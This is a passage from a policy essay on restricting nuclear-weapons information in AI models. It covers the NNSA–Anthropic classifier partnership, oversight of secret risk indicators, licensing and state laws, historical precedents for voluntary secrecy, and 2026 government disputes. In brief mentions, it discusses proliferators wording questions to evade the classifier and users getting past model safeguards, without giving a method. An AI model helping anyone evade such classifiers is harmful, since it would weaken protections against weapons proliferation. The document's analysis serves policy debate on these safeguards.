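If the NNSA's indicators have to stay secret, the people they affect can't check them. The list might be out of date or flag ordinary arms-control research as suspicious, and nobody outside the NNSA and Anthropic would know.

Restricted Data at least comes with some formal checks. The Code of Federal Regulations bars officials from classifying information to hide mistakes, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition, and from classifying information that bears solely on health and safety. Anyone may propose that the Department of Energy declassify something, but they have to describe it, which is difficult without access to it. People with access can also formally challenge a classification.

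Anthropic's account of the classifier includes nothing similar for the indicators. An email user can check the spam folder for the filter's mistakes, but a researcher may never learn that the classifier flagged her. If she does, she can't contest the criteria because she can't read them. Telling her exactly why she was flagged would solve this, but it would also help proliferators word their questions to evade the classifier.

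Some checks would give away very little. Anthropic could publish a general description of what the classifier is not meant to flag, and hear appeals without explaining its decisions in detail. Someone with a clearance who works for neither the NNSA nor Anthropic could read the list, test it on legitimate research and publish their conclusions. The National Research Council's *A Review of the Department of Energy Classification* (1995) similarly recommended that a board of outside experts advise the department on classifying its own secrets, and that legislation ensure meaningful review by the courts. An outside reviewer would be better than none, although people who cannot see the evidence would still have to trust that reviewer.

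### Narrow or broad restriction

The National Research Council also argued for restricting little. It wanted "high fences around narrow areas", meaning very strict security for a few sharply defined subjects and less or none elsewhere. It thought that those who want secrecy should have to justify it, and that the benefits of secrecy should clearly outweigh the drawbacks. It considered the fact that information was already public a strong reason to release it, but not enough on its own.

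The harm from secrecy is easy to underestimate because the people affected don't know what they are missing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission withheld fire-safety documents for about ten years before campaigners noticed. Arms-control researchers outside government need technical information to tell whether a treaty is working. If only officials understand nuclear weapons, voters have to trust what officials say about them. Smyth thought the public's knowledge by 1962 was closer to the minimum necessary than to the maximum desirable.

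The main argument for broad restriction is that releasing information can't be undone. A government that withholds a document out of too much caution can publish it later, but it can't recall a document it has already published, and a developer can't recall an open-weight model. Nobody knows which public facts a model in 2028 will be able to combine, so a fact that seems harmless now might turn out to be important for building a weapon.

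A simple calculation shows how strong this argument can be. (The numbers are invented.) Suppose that publishing something would bring the public a benefit worth 1 a year, but would do net harm worth 500 if it turned out to be dangerous. A year's study would settle which it is. If p is the chance that it is dangerous, waiting for the study is worthwhile when:

500p > 1 − p

This holds whenever p is above about 0.2%, so even a small chance of danger justifies the wait. But the calculation assumes somebody does the study. If nobody does, the formula gives the same answer every year, and after ten years the public has lost 10 without learning anything.

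The figure of 500 also has to be chosen carefully, because anyone can make the formula favour secrecy by entering the full harm of a nuclear explosion. The right number is that harm multiplied by how much this particular information raises the chance of an explosion. That increase could be tiny if the material is well guarded. Secrecy can also do permanent harm, such as a fire that better-informed neighbours might have prevented.

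On balance, broad restriction seems right for classified information and the security details of particular sites, because it can still work there and few people lose much. It seems wrong for general science and policy. People disagree mainly about controlled technology and combinations of public facts, where the decision ought to depend on evidence that hardly anyone outside government has.

Supporters of narrow restriction should change their minds if a controlled trial showed that people with a model got much further than people with a search engine on the tasks that slow real weapons programmes. A confirmed case of a programme saving years by using a model would be even stronger evidence. The Department of Energy could also ask physicists with an ordinary commercial model to find the public sources they would need to design a weapon, then secretly compare their list with the Nth Country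 bibliography. A close match would confirm that models can select sources in an expert's place. It would also suggest that keeping the bibliography secret no longer protects much, which would be a reason to restrict models' answers rather than documents.

Supporters of broad restriction should change their minds if people with security clearances repeatedly tested the best open-weight models, with the safeguards removed, and found that they added little to what a good library offers. Intelligence agencies could also check whether any weapons programme used the Iraqi papers that the US government posted in 2006, or the list of nuclear sites it published by accident in 2009. If none did, the harm from a wrong decision to publish is probably smaller than supporters of restriction fear.

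## Government-industry partnership compared with the alternatives

The government has most of the evidence needed to decide which nuclear information to restrict, but AI companies own the leading models and run the servers. The main example of a partnership between the two is Anthropic's work with the NNSA, announced in August 2025 in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*. Six months later, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, so the partnership is also the main test of whether this approach can last.

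### The argument for partnership

The argument has four premises:

1. The government holds the secrets that an expert needs to tell a dangerous answer from one that only sounds dangerous.
2. Companies hold the models and the traffic, meaning what people ask and what the models answer.
3. Neither side can safely hand over what it has.
4. Both benefit from a filter that government experts help to design and companies run.

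The government's advantage in judging which help is dangerous is clearest for weapon design. Some dangerous help would be ordinary engineering, which a company could hire engineers to judge. Companies have the advantage of seeing their users' traffic, which the government doesn't see. That advantage disappears with open-weight models, because the developer doesn't see the traffic either.

The third premise is somewhat overstated. Anthropic did hand over a copy of Claude, which the NNSA tested in a Top Secret environment. The government could also give security clearances to some of a company's staff, as it does for defence contractors. But neither side can easily hand over most of what it has, which is millions of private conversations for the company and decades of weapons research for the government.

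The fourth premise matters most. It holds only if experts can put much of their judgement into a list that is safe to share. The NNSA's risk indicators suggest that they can do this in part, but nobody outside the partnership knows how much the experts had to leave out.

Someone who thinks fissile material is the real barrier could accept all four premises and still consider the filter nearly useless. The best reply is that the filter takes a few experts a year of part-time work, and the same effort would add very little to the protection of plutonium, so the filter is worth having even if it has only a small chance of mattering. This reply is weaker for more ambitious schemes. A large testing programme, for example, could compete for money and staff with the NNSA's work helping other countries secure their nuclear material.

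The argument also doesn't show that cooperation should be voluntary. Congress could order the same exchange of models and indicators by law.

### Contracts and user data

One objection to partnership is that it gives companies influence. When Anthropic announced a wider partnership with the Department of Energy in December 2025, it listed the nuclear classifier among its past projects with the department. The wider partnership was part of the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in science, and could affect work at all 17 national laboratories. In its 2024 report on the NNSA's tests, Axios had noted that AI companies were racing to get government contracts. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) describes technology companies pitching ideas to keep getting federal contracts while they worked with the White House on secret safety measures.

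Partnership can create a conflict of interest on both sides, because a company that wants contracts has a reason to please the agency that tests its models, and an agency that relies on the company's products has a reason not to find them dangerous. Defenders of partnership can cite Anthropic, which gave up a great deal of government business in 2026 rather than drop two limits on how the military could use Claude. That is good evidence about one company's priorities, but it doesn't remove the conflict. Keeping the officials who test models out of decisions to buy them would help.

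Khlaaf raised another objection in her *Wired* interview, questioning whether largely unregulated private corporations should have access to sensitive national security data. Going by Anthropic's account, the classifier project gave the company little such data, because the NNSA shared only general guidance and indicators that the agency had cleared for release.

Her worry applies better to the Genesis Mission. Anthropic said in its announcement that Claude could draw on fifty years of the department's research, and that Anthropic engineers would build tools with "deep context on scientists' work". The government can reduce the risk by running models on its own computers, as the weapons laboratories do. But the more useful a model is to government scientists, the more the company's engineers are likely to learn about their work.

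Data could also flow from users to the government, since Anthropic hasn't published a rule for what happens after a conversation is correctly flagged. American investigators can already use a warrant or subpoena to demand a company's records, so partnership adds less government access than critics might fear. But it does give the company regular contact with a security agency, and a system that has already picked out the conversations that agency would want. Anthropic could answer much of this objection by publishing when it would pass on a conversation without a legal demand, and how often it had done so.

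### The alternatives

The four main alternatives are for companies to regulate themselves, for the law to require testing, for the government to license models, and for governments to agree on common rules.

| Arrangement | Expertise on weapons | Coverage | Accountability | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership | The NNSA's, as far as it can share it | Companies that join | Mostly the partners checking each other | Lasts while both sides want it |
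| Self-regulation | Consultants and public sources | One company's own models | Readers of the company's reports | The company can change its policy at any time |
| Legal duty to test | The NNSA's, if the law gives it the job | All large developers under that law | Legislators and courts | Lasts until repeal, but needs funding |
| Licensing | The NNSA's, if the licensing body can use it | All large developers, before release | Appeals, though much of the evidence is secret | Lasts until repeal, but open to political pressure |
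| International agreement | Each nuclear-armed state's own | Possibly developers in several countries | Other governments, with difficulty | Each government can withdraw |

#### Self-regulation

A company can act quickly and apply a safeguard to all its own products without outside approval. It can also maintain that safeguard if its relations with the government collapse. Anthropic, for example, owns its classifier and can keep running it without the NNSA, although the indicators would gradually go out of date.

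A voluntary policy shows readers what a company intends, but they can't hold the company to it, and the company can drop the policy as easily as it adopted it. Anthropic removed the nuclear thresholds from its main safety policy in February 2026 without explaining why. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* reported that Anthropic had removed a core safety commitment.

#### A legal duty to test

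In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of the most advanced models to take part in a testing programme run by the Department of Energy before they could release those models. Congress has not passed it.

A law requiring tests of every leading model would keep the expertise that makes partnership attractive and extend it to companies that would rather not join. But at the pace of the NNSA's pilot, it would lead to either a long queue or superficial tests. It would only work if the NNSA could automate most of the testing and save its experts for models that did unexpectedly well.

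Three states have passed laws that put duties on large AI developers, but none of these states can supply the NNSA's expertise. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. These risks include a model giving expert-level help with making or releasing a nuclear weapon, if that help could contribute to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessment before releasing a new frontier model.

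SB 53 excludes the risk from information that is already public in substantially similar form. This seems sensible for an answer found in a textbook, but it is harder to apply when a model combines facts from a hundred documents, because the combination may not be public even though each fact is. Companies may also redact their published documents to protect national security, provided they describe what kind of information they removed and why. A company could therefore comply by publishing only a few general sentences on nuclear risk.

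California requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law generally counts a catastrophic risk as an incident only if it has caused harm, so a model's dangerous answer to a nuclear question probably would not count if nobody had acted on it yet.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows California's law and also covers help with nuclear weapons. Companies will have 72 hours to report an incident and will face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has passed a similar law that also requires annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor without a clearance could check whether a company had followed its own nuclear procedures,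 but not whether the company's conclusion about the risk was right.

These laws are most useful as a backstop. They make it harder for a large company to ignore nuclear risk altogether, and they apply regardless of its relationship with the federal government.

#### Licensing

Under a licensing system, the government would have to approve a model before its release, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must approve a nuclear power plant. In December 2024 a bipartisan group of senators led by Mitt Romney introduced a bill that would have created an office in the Commerce Department with the power to block models that lacked adequate safeguards against biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats. The bill expired when that Congress ended two weeks later.

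The case for licensing is strongest for open-weight models, because developers can't recall them once they are released. But licensing would require the government to decide how much uplift is too much, which a duty to test would not. If that threshold were secret, a company that lost its licence could not effectively challenge the decision, and its competitors could not learn what to avoid. Large companies could manage these burdens more easily than small ones.

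If fissile material is the main barrier, licensing a general-purpose model on nuclear grounds looks disproportionate, because it would hold up the whole product over a risk that guards and inspectors already do the most to control. Supporters of licensing would have to argue mainly from biological and cyber risks, with a nuclear test added because the model was already under review.

#### International arrangements

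American law does not cover Chinese models, and the leading open-weight model is Chinese. An international agreement is the only option that could bring Chinese and American models into the same system, but it is the hardest to arrange because the necessary expertise is secret.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the five countries it recognises as nuclear-weapon states from helping other countries to make nuclear weapons, so the NNSA could hardly give detailed indicators to an international body with staff from all over the world. The IAEA faced a smaller version of this problem in Libya, where it used experts from countries with nuclear weapons to examine the bomb documents.

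AI testing could follow the same principle. Each nuclear-armed state would test its own developers' models against its own secrets, then tell the others only that it had done so. China has the secrets needed to do this, and it has no obvious reason to want more countries to have nuclear weapons. But other governments could not tell whether it had tested a model carefully, or at all.

The European Union started with regulation. Companies that sign the safety chapter of its 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, among others. France is the only EU member with nuclear weapons, so EU regulators would need French help, or the developer's own claims, to judge a nuclear assessment properly.

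#### Companies that don't join

Coverage matters more for nuclear weapons than for most kinds of misuse, because a proliferator needs only one capable model and can choose it carefully. Suppose companies with 60% of all users run a classifier that detects 95% of concerning conversations. If proliferators choose their models the way everyone else does, the classifiers will catch 57% of those conversations (0.60 × 0.95). If proliferators look for a company without a classifier, the classifiers could catch almost none.

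A filter used only by companies in the partnership may still stop some people who want dangerous help, because some are careless and many will start with the product they already use. Those who switch to a model from a company outside the partnership may find it less capable. These reasons justify a cheap filter, but not relying on one. The Frontier Model Forum can spread good practice among the leading developers that belong to it, but it can't make others join.

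### Three precedents for voluntary restraint

Scientists and companies have previously withheld dangerous research without a legal order. Their experience helps predict when voluntary restraint will work and how long it will last.

#### The physicists of 1940

In early 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard asked his colleagues to stop publishing important results on nuclear fission because the results might help Germany. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris declined and published. The Americans who had been withholding their own results then published too, because one group's refusal had made withholding them pointless.

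The war made physicists more willing to withhold research. In 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, organised a committee under the National Research Council to review papers before publication. Journal editors sent the committee papers on fission, and it advised them whether to delay publication. Authors could still receive credit, because a journal could record the date it received a paper and print it after the war.

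The system came slightly too late to stop one important paper. In June 1940 *Physical Review* published the discovery of neptunium, the first element beyond uranium, and British scientists were alarmed that the Americans had allowed its publication. After that, American research on fission largely disappeared from the journals.

The physicists' silence may have done some good. Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard withheld a measurement of graphite that German physicists later got wrong, and Germany relied on scarce heavy water for its reactor research. Historians disagree about how much this mattered, because some Germans understood that purer graphite might work and cost was also an obstacle. The silence also gave information away. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that leading American physicists had stopped publishing in the journals, concluded that they were working on a bomb,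 and wrote to Stalin. His letter was probably not decisive, because Soviet spies had already reported the British project.

The physicists had advantages that AI companies lack. They were a small group who mostly knew one another, they feared the same enemy, and nearly all their results passed through a few journals. The arrangement also had to last only about two years before the Manhattan Project imposed official secrecy.

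#### Cryptography in the early 1980s

Cryptography, the science of codes, was largely a government subject until university researchers began making major discoveries in the 1970s. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government and is separate from the NNSA, worried that the researchers' papers would help foreign governments protect their messages. In 1978 the government put a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, but withdrew the order after protests.

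The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, asked for a discussion with academics, and the American Council on Education set up a study group. In 1981 the group recommended that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought even voluntary review would restrain legitimate research.

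Many researchers took part in the review, and the NSA objected to few papers. Public cryptography still grew into a large field, whose methods now protect online banking and private messages. This good outcome owes more to the NSA's restraint than to the review itself. If the agency had persuaded researchers to suppress the main ideas, the public would have lost far more than it could have known at the time.

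The voluntary approach failed publicly in 1989. Xerox sent the NSA a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle describing two new ciphers, and the agency asked the company not to publish it. Xerox, which had large government contracts, agreed. But a reviewer had given a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer who opposed government control of cryptography, and he posted it on the internet. The case supports two objections to partnership, that companies may have commercial reasons to comply and that people outside the arrangement can undo it.

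#### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

In the third case, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in internet cryptography while testing unreleased models. The companies promptly told the government. They have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

The two companies also tightened security around their most capable models and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop similar attacks. In the statement, they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries. Their experience supports her view, because they found weaknesses independently within months, and a third company could presumably do the same.

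The restraint is only days old, so its main result is unknown. Caputo and colleagues reported that conflicting warnings unsettled markets. So far, though, the companies have published no methods that an attacker could copy. Withholding the methods makes sense here because it gives everyone time to switch to replacement standards that the government has already approved and that don't have these weaknesses.

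If a model worked out a significant nuclear weapons secret, no repair or replacement would eventually make it safe to publish, so the company would have to keep it secret indefinitely. None of the three precedents tested indefinite secrecy by a company. The closest thing to a repair would be better protection for fissile material, which would also help if the secret got out.

### The break with Anthropic

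On 27 February 2026 the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to the Associated Press' *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026). The Pentagon had wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also announced that he was designating the company a "supply chain risk", which could stop military suppliers from working with it.

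The order also covered the Department of Energy, although the dispute was not about proliferation. According to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026), Claude was available across Lawrence Livermore, which has nearly 10,000 scientists and researchers. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reported that agencies had six months to phase out Claude. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem that the department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology".

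The March statement appears to be the NNSA's most recent public comment on the partnership. Neither side has announced whether the work ended or continued after the review. Anthropic may still run the classifier, but that would not show that the NNSA was still testing new models or updating the indicators. If the NNSA has stopped, the classifier relies on its experts' judgments from 2025.

The government sent Anthropic conflicting messages. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in late August a federal judge in California called one of the company's supply chain risk designations "illegal and baseless". A week later, the Commerce Secretary suggested that Anthropic and the president were "in tune", while a senior Pentagon official insisted that the company was still a supply chain risk (FedScoop, *Anthropic faces different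 government responses as Pentagon battle continues*, 2026).

On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains that the Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so the rulings do not directly contradict each other. Anthropic said it was considering a further challenge. By then the Pentagon was already moving its classified work to other companies' models and expected to finish by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

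The break also hurt the government. In June, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* that parts of the NSA had lost access to Anthropic's most powerful model. At the time, the United States and its closest intelligence allies were warning that advanced AI could soon speed up cyberattacks.

A dispute over military uses of AI could put unrelated safety work, including nuclear safeguards, at risk, because either side could leave the NNSA partnership for reasons unconnected with nuclear weapons. The two sides could still cooperate when both saw an urgent need, as Anthropic was consulting the government closely about cryptography by the end of the year. A proliferation risk that develops slowly is less likely to create such urgency.

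A more durable arrangement would separate testing from purchasing. The NNSA could have its own legal authority and budget to test any company's models, even if the government refused to buy from that company. Working with several companies would also be safer, because a dispute with one would not end the effort.

### The executive order and the export controls

In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, explains how it works. Government agencies develop a classified test of cyber capabilities, and a model that crosses a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks for up to 30 days of access before the developer first releases the model to "trusted partners", such as companies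 that run critical infrastructure.

The framework concerns cyberattacks, not nuclear weapons, but any classified test of AI models for nuclear risks would raise the same oversight problem. Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. The order also contains no public criteria for choosing trusted partners. In November, The Information reported that officials would not disclose details of the framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026).

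Liu proposes that federally funded research centres assess the tests while government agencies keep the final decision. The centres already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, so her proposal largely avoids the usual objection that publishing the tests would help attackers. They don't depend on AI companies for money. Liu also wants the government's standards agency to publish criteria for trusted partners. She accepts that an extra assessor would take time and money, but thinks this is manageable.

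Her solution would need adjusting for nuclear risk, because Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia are themselves federally funded research centres that work for the NNSA and could not provide an outside check on it. JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists with security clearances, would be a better model. In 2006 it reviewed the weapons laboratories' estimates of how long the plutonium parts of warheads last, and the government released an unclassified summary. A similar review of the NNSA's AI tests could show the public whether the method was sound without revealing the test questions.

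The government went beyond voluntary measures almost immediately. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury Secretary with concerns that users could get past the safeguards on Anthropic's new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The next night, the government imposed export controls on both models. Axios' *They screwed us* gives both sides' accounts. Officials said Anthropic had failed to "honor" the executive order and had released the models despite knowing about the danger. Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved the release of Fable 5, and a source close to the company denied that it had refused to fix the problem.

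The order banned all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone, presumably because it could not reliably separate foreign users from Americans. Fable 5 was widely available again by 1 July. Mythos 5 came back only for American organisations that the government had approved, the Associated Press reported in Newsday.

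Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. It gives officials some of the power of licensing, but has no published rules or regular way to appeal. One advantage for testing models for nuclear risks is that a company would hesitate to refuse an NNSA request if it knew that officials could take its best model off the market overnight.

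It could also discourage companies from looking for problems. If a developer's own test suggested that a new model could give serious help with a weapon, reporting the result might lead to advice from the NNSA, or it might cost the company nearly three weeks of sales. A company that expected to lose sales would have a reason to test less thoroughly. The December announcement on cryptography is some evidence against this, since Anthropic and OpenAI both reported serious findings after seeing what had happened in June. But those findings were about weaknesses in other people's systems, which are easier to report than a fault in one's own product.

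Export controls may also be the wrong tool. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, argues that these controls have worked much less well on software and data than on physical goods. This fits the view that controlling fissile material is the best way to stop proliferation. Inspectors can check for missing uranium by weighing it and examining container seals, but copying a file leaves the original in place.

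### Britain and the order of testing

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. An official said the policy applied "because they're American companies" and aimed to secure American systems first (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute. The UK had relied on voluntary access since 2023, so it had no legal way to require access.

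The executive order's tests are about cyberattacks, and there is no public sign that the request came with a nuclear test. The delay could therefore postpone British work on other risks with no American tests to replace it. A short delay would do little harm if the Americans tested the same things as the British.

It also makes it harder to work with Britain, an obvious partner. Britain has its own nuclear weapons designers, and a 1958 agreement lets it exchange secret information about nuclear weapons with the United States. British experts could check the NNSA's questions or test a model separately, which would provide some of the outside review that secrecy otherwise prevents. If the United States won't let its closest nuclear partner see a model until American testers have finished, a wider agreement that includes China seems unlikely any time soon.
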